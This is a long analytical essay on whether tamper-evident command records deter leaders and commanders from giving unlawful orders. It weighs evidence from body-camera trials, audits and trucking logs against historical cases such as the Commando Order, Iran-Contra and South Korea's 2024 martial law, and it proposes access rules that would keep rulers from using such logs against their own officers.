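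The opposing view is that a record documents conduct but doesn't change it unless a penalty is likely. An issuer who expects no penalty loses nothing by signing an order, and American judges, prosecutors and presidents have many ways to prevent a penalty. Observation restrains people mainly when the observer can dismiss, fine or shame them, and a head of state may have no such observer. A valid signature might even make an unlawful order easier to carry out, because a technician who sees it may feel that someone else is responsible.

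Both views fit a simple model, in which an issuer holds back if:

gain < penalty × r × s × a

Here r is the chance that a record ties the issuer to the order, s is the chance that a reviewer sees the record, and a is the chance that the reviewer acts on it. In the invented figures below, the gain is 1 and the penalty is 10, so the threat works only if the expected penalty is above 1.

| Situation | Record exists (r) | Reviewer sees it (s) | Reviewer acts (a) | Expected penalty |
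|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Better log | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| Better review | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Better log and review | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.58 |
| Reviewers who always act | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.50 |

A nearly perfect log almost doubles the expected penalty but still leaves the unlawful order worth giving. Better review alone also fails to deter the order, because half of such orders leave no record to review. Improvements to the log soon reach a limit because r cannot quite double from 0.5, whereas the chance of action could rise fivefold from 0.2.

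The model leaves out that deterrence depends on the chances as the issuer sees them, and that these chances affect one another. A better log could also raise a, because a prosecutor who would not charge a general on the word of two soldiers might do so with a signed order. It could lower s if it buried the order among 72,000 routine messages. A penalty of ten times the gain is also a high assumption. If a leader thinks an order will save his office, the penalty may be worth only twice the gain, and the better log and review would then yield 0.32. A leader who expects to abolish the reviewers can treat s and a as zero.

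### Police body cameras

In the first randomised trial of body cameras, police officers used force 8 times in 489 shifts with cameras and 17 times in 499 shifts without. Ariel and colleagues ran the trial in Rialto, California, for a year from February 2012, randomly assigning shifts worked by 54 frontline officers to have cameras or not. Officers with cameras had to record nearly every encounter and tell people that they were being filmed.

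With so few incidents, chance could account for much of the difference. Force was estimated to be about twice as frequent without cameras as with them, but the margin of error ran from slightly less frequent to nearly five times as frequent. Force also fell on the shifts without cameras. Rialto had 67 incidents in the year before the trial, so half the shifts would normally have produced about 34, but the shifts without cameras had only 17. The same officers worked both kinds of shift and may have carried their restraint from one to the other. Something else may also have changed in the department, whose chief, Farrar, was one of the researchers.

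A much larger trial in Washington, DC, found no benefit. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, reports that the city's police randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers. Those officers reported 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year than the others, a difference well within the range of chance, and complaints did not fall either. The officers assigned cameras did use them, uploading about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

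Yokum and colleagues checked whether something had hidden a real effect of the cameras. About a third of calls brought together officers with and without cameras, so restraint could have spread between them, but neither group's use of force changed after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones might already have had the same effect as the cameras, so the researchers also looked at force used at night, when fewer bystanders are filming, and again found no effect.

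The amount of footage suggests another explanation. At 11 minutes a video, each officer recorded about 120 hours a year, and all 1,189 together recorded about 145,000. Watching it all would take more than 70 people working full time. Officers could reasonably expect nobody to watch their footage unless someone complained. In the model's terms, r was close to 1 and s may have been tiny.

In *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) combined the results of 30 studies, including these two. On average, police use of force fell by 6.8%, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 19.5% to a rise of 7.9%. Complaints fell by 16.6%, a change less likely to be due to chance. Officers may have behaved better, or people may have been less willing to complain when footage could contradict them.

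Use of force fell by 15.8% where departments gave officers little or no choice about when to record, and rose by 22.1% where officers had wide discretion. Chance could explain either figure alone, but the trend from strict to loose rules was statistically significant. In the five studies where officers complied most closely with the trial's instructions, force fell by 29.2%. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the trials themselves because the trials did not randomly assign departments to strict or loose rules. A department with strict camera rules may also supervise its officers more closely.

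Later findings are still mixed. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a US Justice Department guide to evaluations, rates an Australian programme as having negative effects on force and complaints, and a Turkish one as promising. Braga, MacDonald and McCabe (2022), in *Body-worn cameras, lawful police stops, and NYPD officer compliance*, compared 40 New York precincts and found that officers with cameras filed about 39% more reports of stops. They attribute the rise to better documentation. Better documentation could also have affected the Rialto and Washington results, because both trials counted the force that officers reported. If cameras reduced force but made officers report a larger share of it, the two effects could cancel out. Likewise, unlawful orders in a new command record might rise in its first year only because fewer went unlogged.

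The weak results for police may understate how much a record affects deliberate decisions. An officer in a street struggle has little time to think about a camera, while Ruiz has to fill in a form and enter a PIN before her drones move. But a record may influence senior leaders less, because a patrol officer has a supervisor who can watch the footage, while a general has few superiors and a head of state has none. Studies of other occupations add little evidence, since researchers have seldom run randomised trials of cameras outside policing, according to *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, the plan for one such trial.

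### Emails to hospital staff

A hospital trial comes closest to separating the effect of a record from the effect of a response. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's software detected each of them opening the file of a patient they were not treating. The same night, the hospital emailed 219 of them, chosen at random, to say that it had identified them as having opened a file without a known work reason and that doing so violated privacy. The other 225 were not contacted.

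Only 4 of the warned employees (2%) intruded again by the end of July, compared with 90 of those not warned (40%), who made 326 further intrusions. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

The software logged both groups equally, so the difference came from the email. The email told employees that someone was checking, but it also reminded them of the rule, and the trial cannot show which mattered more. Nearly all the repeat intrusions, 313 of 326, involved the same patient as before, so the email mostly kept people from returning to a file they had already opened. Some warned employees may have switched to a colleague's password, in which case the log would have recorded their intrusions under the wrong name. Most of the medical staff surveyed by Hassidim and colleagues had used a colleague's password at some time. Culbertson had a commercial interest in the result as chief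 executive and co-founder of Protenus, which sells software for detecting such intrusions.

*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* reports a similar result from a survey at a Taiwanese medical centre. Staff who thought punishment more certain or more severe were more inclined to follow the privacy rules. But the 303 responses measured intentions, which staff may not act on.

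The hospital result probably carries over to technicians, staff officers and commanders of Ruiz's rank. If a legal officer wrote to her on the evening of the grain-truck strike to ask about the boundary, she would have a reason to check the next order more carefully. For a general, the message would have to come from someone who could affect his career. An outside body could easily send a head of state the same kind of notice, but the hospital trial is weak evidence of how he would react, because an employee gains so little from reading a neighbour's file that even a vague threat can outweigh it, whereas a leader may expect an unlawful order to win a war.

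### Truck drivers and their hours

American truck drivers used to record their working hours in paper logbooks, which they could easily falsify. From 18 December 2017, the Department of Transportation required nearly all large trucks to carry devices that log the hours electronically. The rule was meant to prevent accidents caused by tired drivers, and the department had estimated that it would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

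*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) studied the effects of a federal rule requiring monitoring devices in trucks, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. It compared smaller firms, which mostly waited until the rule forced them to install the devices, with eight large firms that had installed them years earlier (University of Arkansas, *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*). Violations of the limits on drivers' hours fell by 43% among firms with a single truck.

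*Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports that the worst violations fell by about 36% soon after the rule began, and by more than 50% once the government started enforcing it strictly in April 2018. Strict enforcement may also have pushed late adopters to install the device, so the extra fall does not isolate the effect of penalties.

Crashes did not fall, and Heavy Duty Trucking reported that they rose by 11.6% in the worst-affected group and by 9% among firms with two to 20 trucks. At single-truck firms, violations for speeding, following too closely and other unsafe driving rose by 26%. In the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, Balthrop attributes this to drivers trying to fit their routes into the hours allowed. Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement, meaning that people stop breaking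 the monitored rule and break another instead.

An analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* disputes the finding on speeding. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after and found a dramatic industry-wide fall in speeding violations. He credits systems that show managers how fast their trucks are going, which firms often adopt along with the logging devices. His comparison has no control group, but his explanation is plausible for firms whose managers look at the data. It is less plausible for single-truck drivers, who are often their own managers.

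An earlier government study found that trucks with electronic logs had 11.7% fewer crashes than trucks without them, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The study covered only 11 firms, most of them large, and firms that chose the devices before the rule required them may already have been safer.

Displacement could easily occur among generals too, because it depends on what a log leaves out, not on the driver's low rank. Suppose the command record checks the boundary and hours of each strike but not how long anyone looked for civilians. A commander under pressure would respect the boundary and spend less time looking for them. He could also give the strike to an allied militia that keeps no log.

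### Surprise audits of Brazilian mayors

Mayors are more like national leaders than truck drivers are. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to check their spending of federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compared municipalities undergoing their first audit with others that had been audited before. Because a lottery chose both groups, the difference between them shows the effect of the earlier audit. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities that had been audited before.

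Every municipality already had accounts and faced the same lottery, so the earlier audit probably changed how likely mayors thought they were to be caught and punished. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, the chance of an audit was 1.3% in a single lottery, but between 8.6% and 26.4% over a mayor's term, depending on the state. Mayors who heard about other audits also reacted, with corruption falling by 7.5% in municipalities that had local radio and an audited neighbour.

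Using a statistical model, Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the fall to fear of legal consequences. Voters' power to remove corrupt mayors explained much less. Past audits raised the chance of a police investigation or conviction by only about half a percentage point, from a base of 3%. However, J-PAL notes that the legal effect was largely confined to places with a judicial district. Audits did not reduce mismanagement, such as misfiled documents, for which mayors had less to fear from a court.

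An 8% fall is modest, since the auditors found that about 30% of the money they examined had been diverted. Larger increases in the risk of an audit have had larger effects, according to other studies that Avis and colleagues describe:

- Zamboni and Litschig (2015) studied 120 Brazilian municipalities that the government had told in advance that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised the risk by about 20 percentage points and cut the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%.
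- Olken (2007) studied Indonesian villages in which 24% of the reported spending on an infrastructure project was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced that share by eight percentage points.
- Bobonis and colleagues (2015) found that audit reports published just before elections in Puerto Rico reduced corruption, but only for a short time. Unlike Brazilian mayors, politicians there could predict when auditors would come.

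The Brazilian audits had less effect on officials below the mayor. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that the audits removed corrupt politicians but did little to change bureaucrats' conduct, although corrupt bureaucrats could face severe penalties. In the short run, only management practices improved, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

A general resembles a mayor in that he controls many people and much money, but the auditors and judges answer to someone else. The Brazilian evidence therefore supports choosing some of a general's orders at random for outside review, even if the chance of picking any one order is low. Other commanders should also hear about each audit, as neighbouring mayors did through local radio, and a force could announce an audit without revealing the orders. The comparison does not hold for a head of state, who, like Brazil's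 federal government, is the one sending the auditors. President Trump, for example, dismissed about 17 inspectors general in a day.

### The threat of an international court

Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, examined intentional killings of civilians by governments and rebel groups between 1989 and 2011 in countries that had experienced civil war. Governments that had joined the court killed fewer civilians, and killings also fell as the court became more active. The evidence for rebels was weaker and mainly concerned groups that wanted recognition from their own people or from foreign governments. Jo and Simmons attribute the results partly to fear of prosecution and partly to the social consequences of being branded a criminal.

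Critics doubt that the court caused the fall. Chapman and Chaudoin (2013), in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*, found that non-democracies with weak courts and a history of political violence tended not to join. The governments that joined may therefore already have intended to kill fewer civilians. Jo and Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between countries, but a government's intentions are hard to measure. Their data also end before the court's first conviction, in March 2012, so they show a response only to the threat of conviction. Cronin-Furman (2013), in *Managing Expectations*, argues that the chance of prosecution is too low to outweigh what leaders hope to gain from mass killing.

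Prosecution can also give leaders a reason to keep fighting if they expect an arrest warrant after the war. *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (Prorok 2017) found that the International Criminal Court's involvement made civil wars less likely to end when leaders faced little risk of punishment at home.

This research covers the relevant people but does not test the effect of a command record. It measures how the prospect of prosecution affects conduct, and the quality of the evidence available to prosecutors varies from war to war. If Jo and Simmons are right that the threat of prosecution already has some effect, a record that made prosecution easier could strengthen that threat. On Cronin-Furman's account, better evidence would help only if someone could also arrest the leader.

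### Control, review and response

The settings where conduct improved most had some features that a command record could copy.

| Setting | Who controlled the recording | What followed a recorded breach | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police with wide discretion | Mostly the officer | Varied by department | Force up 22.1%, possibly by chance |
| Police with little discretion | Mostly the department | Varied by department | Force down 15.8%, possibly by chance |
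| Hospital, no email | The computer system | Nothing during the trial | 40% repeated |
| Hospital, with email | The computer system | A warning the same night | 2% repeated |
| Truck drivers | An electronic device | Penalties at roadside inspections | Worst breaches down 36%, then over 50% |
| Brazilian mayors | Outside auditors checked the accounts | A public report, sometimes prosecution | Corruption down 8% |

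The evidence is strongest for combining routine review with a response, because the hospital varied the response while keeping the log the same. Taking control of the recording away from the person recorded is plausible as a further safeguard, but the evidence for it comes mainly from comparisons between police departments. Prompt review may matter less if the penalty is serious. The hospital sent its email the same night, while Brazil's auditors looked back over three or four years of spending and still had an effect.

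To apply these findings, a force could make its machines reject unlogged orders and have an outside office select, say, 5% of orders at random each day and send questions to the issuers within 24 hours. If Ruiz gave 20 orders in a month, the chance that the office would select at least one would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). This would probably restrain her more than a perfect log that nobody read. A general who gave only two orders a month would have about a 10% chance of selection, so the office should review a larger share of orders from senior issuers.

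### Lawful decisions that people avoid

Recording can also discourage lawful but risky decisions, though the police evidence gives little support to the fear that officers withdraw from their work to avoid criticism. Lum and colleagues found that arrests fell by 3.9% and street stops by 12%, but chance could explain both. The fall in stops also depended on one study in Mesa, Arizona, in which officers reported their own activity. Without that study, stops rose by 1%. Activity that officers started themselves rose by 3.8%, again possibly by chance, and CrimeSolutions rates the Australian programme as effective at increasing field interviews.

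More worryingly, officers with cameras suffered 15.9% more assaults and resistance on average, though the range included a small fall. Ariel and colleagues suggest that some officers become so self-conscious that they lose control of an encounter. Officers may also report more assaults when they have them on film.

The best evidence on senior officials comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that nobody kept a lasting record. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less willing to voice disagreement after that. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within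 the FOMC*, used software to analyse the members' language and found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. They judged that the better preparation outweighed the added conformity.

These officials changed how they spoke even though they faced no criminal penalty and nobody outside the Federal Reserve would read their words for five years. This supports the view that a record can influence powerful people through their reputations alone. But they were discussing interest rates, and speaking more carefully is much easier than giving up a war aim. The fall in open disagreement would also be more dangerous at a military headquarters, where a staff officer's objection may be the last chance to stop an unlawful order.

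In the deterrence model, the same improvements can stop both unlawful and lawful orders. Suppose Ruiz could order a lawful but risky strike to protect a convoy. Most of the benefit would go to the people in the convoy, so her own gain is 0.1, a tenth of what the unlawful order would bring her. Suppose reviewers wrongly punish 2% of the lawful orders they see. With the original log and review, her expected penalty is 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.03, and she gives the order. With the better log and review, it is 10 × 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.16, and she holds back. If the reviewers halved their error rate to 1%, the expected penalty would fall to 0.08 and she would give the order.

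Ruiz might also fall back on vague orders that let the planning AI choose the targets. Reviewers could discourage this by asking about such orders as often as they ask about strikes. They should also see the requests for help that commanders refused, with the reasons, because a log of strikes alone would include the farmhouse Ruiz hit but not the convoy she failed to protect.

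## What leaders have done when their orders were recorded

The evidence on heads of state comes mainly from individual cases. Five cases between 1942 and 2025 can be compared on whether anyone recorded the order, whether the leader knew of the recording, whether knowing restrained him, and how people later used the record.

### A signed order to kill prisoners

In *Order to military headquarters and the SS*, Hitler (1942) told German forces in Europe and Africa to kill all enemy commandos, even those in uniform who tried to surrender. Killing soldiers who surrendered was already a war crime. The order, known as the Commando Order and dated 18 October, has a file number, Hitler's signature and a list of who received each of its 12 numbered copies.

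Hitler probably put the order in writing because he needed distant commanders to do something some would have preferred to avoid, and they could more easily have ignored a rumour of what he wanted. In the last paragraph, he threatened to punish any officer who failed to pass the order on or acted against it.

Hitler's staff worried about who else might read his 1942 order to kill captured commandos. The next day Alfred Jodl, the chief of the armed forces' operations staff, sent out a supplement in which Hitler gave his reasons. *Orders to commanding officers that all captured commandos are to be exterminated* (Hitler and Jodl, 1942) specified that the supplement was for commanders only and that the headquarters receiving it had to make sure all copies were returned and destroyed. The navy was stricter at lower levels. *Cover letter and Hitler's order to military commands and the SS* (Hitler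 and Wagner, 1942) barred flotilla leaders from passing on the order in writing. They had to tell their subordinates aloud and then hand their own copy to a higher headquarters for destruction.

Fear of exposure therefore changed how the order was distributed but not what it required. The precautions also failed, because the twelfth copy survived and was enough to prove what the order said. At Nuremberg a prosecutor read it aloud and drew the judges' attention to the number of copies, according to the transcript in the Mazal Library. The tribunal convicted Jodl, partly for distributing the order, and the Allies hanged him in October 1946. Hitler had killed himself the year before. The order reached a court only because Germany lost the war and its enemies captured the files.

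### Iran-Contra

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and helped the contras, rebels in Nicaragua, while Congress prohibited military aid to them. *Reagan/Bush Iran/Contra Scandal* (Walsh, 1993), by the independent counsel who investigated, dates the public exposure of both operations to October and November 1986.

In November 1985, the CIA helped with a missile shipment to Iran without the presidential finding that a covert action needs. It then asked for a finding that would cover the shipment retroactively. Reagan signed it on 5 December, according to the chapter of Walsh's report posted by the Federation of American Scientists. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, kept the document. He later testified that the CIA had prepared it as a "cover-your-ass" effort (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

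On 21 November 1986 Poindexter learned that Justice Department officials were on their way to the White House, and he tore up the finding. He told Congress that it wrongly portrayed the sales as a swap of arms for hostages (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Its destruction led to a dispute over whether the president had approved the shipment. Reagan said he could not recall signing the finding, and the White House maintained that he never had, according to another Los Angeles Times (1987) article.

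Poindexter and his aide Oliver North also deleted thousands of messages from the White House's internal mail system that month, but investigators recovered many of them from backup tapes that neither man controlled. North's secretary retyped several old memos to remove references to the contras.

The tapes were good evidence partly because the people writing the messages had not expected anyone to keep them. A command record lacks that advantage, because it can deter the people issuing orders only if they know about it.

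The criminal cases mostly collapsed. According to the National Archives, juries convicted North on three counts and Poindexter on five, but appeals judges threw out all eight convictions because testimony the men had given Congress under immunity had tainted their trials. A court dismissed the case against one CIA official on national security grounds. President George H. W. Bush pardoned two defendants before trial. One was Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, whose handwritten notes had reached Walsh's team years after investigators first asked for such material.

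### South Korea's telephone orders

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where lawmakers were gathering to vote against it. General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, testified that Yoon had told him by secure phone to "drag out the people inside". According to The Korea Times (2025), Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun disputed this, saying he had told commanders to get out the *yowon* (the troops inside), not the *euiwon* (the lawmakers). Another general, Lee Jin-woo, testified that Yoon had told him to break down the door and drag people out. But The Asia Business Daily's *Former Capital Defense Commander Jinwoo Lee* reports that Lee remembered part of what Yoon had said only when his aide reminded him, and that he did not think Yoon had used the word "lawmaker".

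Korea Herald journalist Yoon Min-sik (2025) reports in *‘Show police your guns, they’ll get scared’* that the phones blocked recording, but the system kept the times of calls. Prosecutors alleged that President Yoon had later tried to keep investigators away from three commanders' phones, asking what good a secure phone was "if anyone could see it". He denied ordering anyone to delete records.

Police obtained the phone server with its call records from 1 March 2024 onwards. They found that someone had remotely erased user data for Yoon and two other officials three days after the declaration (The Asia Business Daily's *Police Complete Acquisition of Secure Phone Server in Insurrection Case*). Prosecutors charged the former head of presidential security with destroying evidence, but a court acquitted him in May 2026 because the prosecutors had not proved intent (The Asia Business Daily's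 *Park Jongjun, Former Presidential Security Chief, Acquitted in First Trial*).

Yoon's administration also created a false record. He had declared martial law without the ministers' signatures required by law. After the attempt failed, aides prepared a document to make it look as though he had followed the procedure. The prime minister and the defence minister allegedly signed it, and it was later destroyed with Yoon's permission. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports his seven-year sentence for this and other offences.

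Subordinates restrained the operation that night. Kwak said he asked his field commanders whether to fire warning shots or cut off the electricity, and they told him no (The Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*). Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let the troops' helicopters into Seoul's airspace because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters landed more than an hour after the declaration, according to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. Lawmakers passed their resolution within two and a half hours of the declaration. The defence ministry later honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders (Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025)).

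In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. The court accepted that he gave the order to drag people out and noted that he called the national police chief six times (translated in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*). In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection (Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*). The appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors want the death penalty (EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026)). In September, five commanders received prison terms of nine to 18 years, and Kwak's was the shortest (The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026)).

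In a separate case, Yoon was sentenced to 30 years for ordering drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law. An appeals court cut the sentence to 23 years on 4 December 2026 (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026)). His lawyers said the flights were a response to North Korea's launches of balloons carrying rubbish. A command record could have shown the drones' route and who ordered it, but to learn which explanation was true, a court would still have needed evidence of what the planners told one another.

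### A wiped server in Britain

A British public inquiry is examining allegations that special forces soldiers unlawfully killed Afghans, including detainees, between 2010 and 2013. No court has found that anyone ordered such killings. The soldiers wrote a report after each raid, knowing that their superiors would read it. In several reports they gave much the same account, saying they had sent a detainee back into a building to help search it and shot him when he produced a weapon. In some raids, the dead outnumbered the weapons found. In 2011 officers at headquarters exchanged emails doubting these accounts.

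The reports therefore raised suspicion even though the people who wrote them controlled what went into them. But military police had trouble getting the rest of the evidence. Lawyers for the inquiry said that in 2016 headquarters permanently deleted an unknown amount of data from a special forces server shortly before investigators were due to copy it, although the police had told staff to preserve the data. The police investigation ended in 2019 without a prosecution.

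### The Signal chat

Defense Secretary Hegseth's Signal messages in March 2025 broke security rules, and the inquiry did not examine whether the strikes in Yemen were lawful. The case is still useful because one set of records survived on an official system while another was disappearing from a private one.

The DoD Inspector General (2025) compared an emailed strike plan with a message Hegseth posted on Signal. The general in charge of the operation had emailed the plan, marked secret, for Hegseth's attention at 20:54 on 14 March. At 11:44 the next morning, Hegseth posted launch and strike times to a Signal group of 19 people. His message repeated much of the email, so investigators could show where his information had come from.

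Some of the private messages had been deleted automatically, so the investigators asked for a fuller transcript that the White House counsel's office had assembled. The Pentagon refused to give its inspector general a copy because it had not created the transcript. Officials who use a private account for government business must copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. The inspector general found that Hegseth and his office had not kept the chat as the law required.

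Hegseth wrote that he had decided, "in my sole discretion", that the details were unclassified or that he could safely declassify them. The inspector general agreed that he had that authority, but found that he had broken the rules against using a personal phone and an unapproved app. Hegseth called the result "Total exoneration" (PBS's *Read the full report on Hegseth's use of Signal*).

### Which responses a log would stop

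| Case | What the record contained | Did the issuer know? | Did it restrain him? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commando Order | The full signed text | Yes | No, he only limited the copies | Prosecutors used it at Nuremberg |
| Iran-Contra | A late finding and staff messages | Yes, but apparently not about the tapes | No | Exposure, then vacated convictions and pardons |
| South Korea | Call times but not words | Probably | No, but officers delayed | Convictions, some still under appeal |
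| British special forces | Raid reports and emails, but no proven unlawful order | The soldiers knew of their reports | Unclear | Suspicion, deletion and no prosecution |
| Signal chat | Strike details | Yes, with automatic deletion | No | A finding that he broke department rules |

A tamper-evident log works best against destruction and forgery. If outside holders had kept the hash of Reagan's finding and custodians had kept an encrypted copy, Poindexter would have gained nothing by tearing it up. The entry's timestamp would also have shown that the president signed after the shipment. The same check would have exposed the memos that North's secretary retyped and the document that Yoon's aides prepared. For the British server, a log would have revealed missing entries, but investigators could have recovered their contents only from copies stored elsewhere.

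Withholding a transcript is harder to prevent. A log entry would show that the transcript existed, but the Pentagon could still withhold it unless a court and other custodians held enough shares of the key to open the file without the Pentagon's help.

Leaders can keep orders out of a log by giving them aloud, but spoken orders are less useful when machines reject any order that isn't logged. Yoon could give Kwak orders by telephone because Kwak's soldiers could act on spoken orders. If Kwak had commanded such machines instead, he would have had to sign an order before they would move, and the record would have named him but not Yoon.

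Leaders can partly escape accountability for recorded orders by wording them vaguely. A required field for the target would have made clear whether the order meant lawmakers or troops. But a leader could still write "restore order in the chamber", and a capable planning AI could interpret that as readily as an ambitious aide would.

A log cannot stop a leader from getting a legal opinion as cover. In August 2002, secret US Justice Department memos advised the CIA that its harsh interrogation methods did not amount to torture. The CIA videotaped some of the interrogations and destroyed 92 tapes in 2005. A log could have preserved the tapes, but the memos would still have protected the interrogators. In 2009 the attorney general promised not to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and stayed within the department's advice. A log can at least show whether the advice came before the act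 and which facts the lawyers had.

A command record also cannot prevent a pardon. In 1996, South Korean courts convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, for their roles in the 1979 mutiny and the 1980 killings at Gwangju. The government pardoned both the following year, which ended their punishment but left the evidence in place.

### When subordinates asked for it in writing

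The best evidence that records can restrain leaders comes from officials who insisted on them. In July 1970 President Nixon approved a plan for burglaries, mail opening and surveillance aimed at domestic radicals. An aide, Tom Charles Huston, signed the memo announcing it. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover objected and told the attorney general that the bureau would seek his authorisation in individual cases. Nixon withdrew the plan within days.

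Hoover also wanted to protect the FBI from rivals and scandal. Nixon's staff got around him in 1971 by forming their own team, which broke into the office of a psychiatrist treating Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. John Ehrlichman, a senior adviser, had approved a "covert operation" in a memo, on condition that it was "not traceable". Prosecutors later used the memo to convict him.

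In January 2003, the threat of a signed memo led Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to suspend harsh interrogation methods that he had approved in writing for Guantánamo Bay. Alberto Mora, the navy's general counsel, had complained in person without success. On 15 January he gave the Pentagon's chief lawyer a draft memo calling the methods unlawful and warned that he would sign it that afternoon. The suspension came the same day, and in April Rumsfeld approved a narrower list.

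Leaders sometimes sign when subordinates ask for a written order. In October 1993 the Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, wanted one before he used tanks against the parliament building in Moscow. President Yeltsin sent it, and the tanks opened fire. Officials preparing to kill disabled people in Germany in 1939 also wanted written authority, and Hitler signed a short authorisation that he backdated to the first day of the war. Historians have found no comparable signed order from him for the murder of Europe's Jews.

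A rule that machines accept only logged orders would make Hoover's demand for a written record automatic, but the demand would lose part of its effect. When Hoover or Mora insisted on putting things in writing, each was also warning that a senior official thought the plan was illegal and might resist it. Logging every order would not convey that warning. A closer substitute would be to let a legal officer attach a signed objection, which the issuer would have to open and answer before the order took effect.

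### Why the known cases mislead

A leader who drops an unlawful order because it would be recorded usually leaves nothing to investigate. Suppose 100 leaders consider such an order, the record deters 60, and ten of the 40 who go ahead are discovered. All ten cases will look like failures of deterrence, as would any discovered cases if the record had deterred more leaders or none. Known cases can therefore show how undeterred leaders respond to a record, but not how often records deter.

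The same cases may make records look more reliable as evidence than they are. Historians can study the Commando Order because copies survived, and the White House messages because of the tapes. If someone destroyed every copy of an order and nobody talked, historians have no case to study. Accounts of officials who demanded written orders are also biased, since they often come from the officials themselves, who have reason to stress their own courage.

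### A record in the ruler's hands

A ruler can also use a good record against his own officers. Hitler's supplement to the Commando Order required commanders to report officers who failed to carry it out "through some weakness". In March 1944 Alexander zu Dohna-Schlobitten, a German staff officer in Italy, refused to sign an order to execute 15 captured American soldiers. Others had the men shot, and the army dismissed him.

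After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey's government used server data from ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, to identify suspected members of the movement it blamed, including military officers. In December 2017 prosecutors admitted that they had wrongly linked 11,480 people to the app. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkish courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of guilt.

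A command record would hold more revealing data, such as how long each officer took to pass on an order and what questions the officer asked. Suppose 200 officers receive an order to clear a square of protesters, and most relay it within a minute. A search could immediately list the ten slowest, and the ruler could replace them before the operation began. Much of the resistance in Seoul was foot-dragging of this kind. The Constitutional Court partly credited the Assembly's quick vote to the "passive" way soldiers and police did their duty. With a perfect log, Yoon could have seen who was being passive while he still had time to act.

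Afterwards, though, the same log might protect an officer. Colonel Cho Seong-hyun became known for telling his troops not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Forethought thinks refusals by commanders that night probably prevented a greater catastrophe. But in August 2026 prosecutors indicted Cho over the deployment, arguing that his actions "Cannot Be Seen as Refusal of Orders" (The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*). Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that they have evidence he told the units waiting at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons. A full, timestamped recording of his orders would help a court decide whether he was stopping, delaying or preparing to join the operation.

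Permanent records can also bind officers to a ruler. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke openly to his generals about the extermination of the Jews and had the speech recorded. Some historians think he wanted his listeners to know that they shared the guilt and could not later claim ignorance. An officer who has already signed one unlawful order has a similar reason to keep the ruler in power.

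Access rules could reduce these dangers. A headquarters needs to know whether its order has taken effect, but it does not need an immediate, searchable list of everyone who hesitated. The system could encrypt officers' questions and objections and split the key between a court and other custodians. It could also log every search and send the entry to the outside holders, so that a ruler who looked for slow officers would leave evidence. These rules would protect an officer who asked awkward questions better than one who refused outright, because the ruler would see that the refusing officer's drones had not moved.

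## Orders to seize power, when the reviewers may not survive

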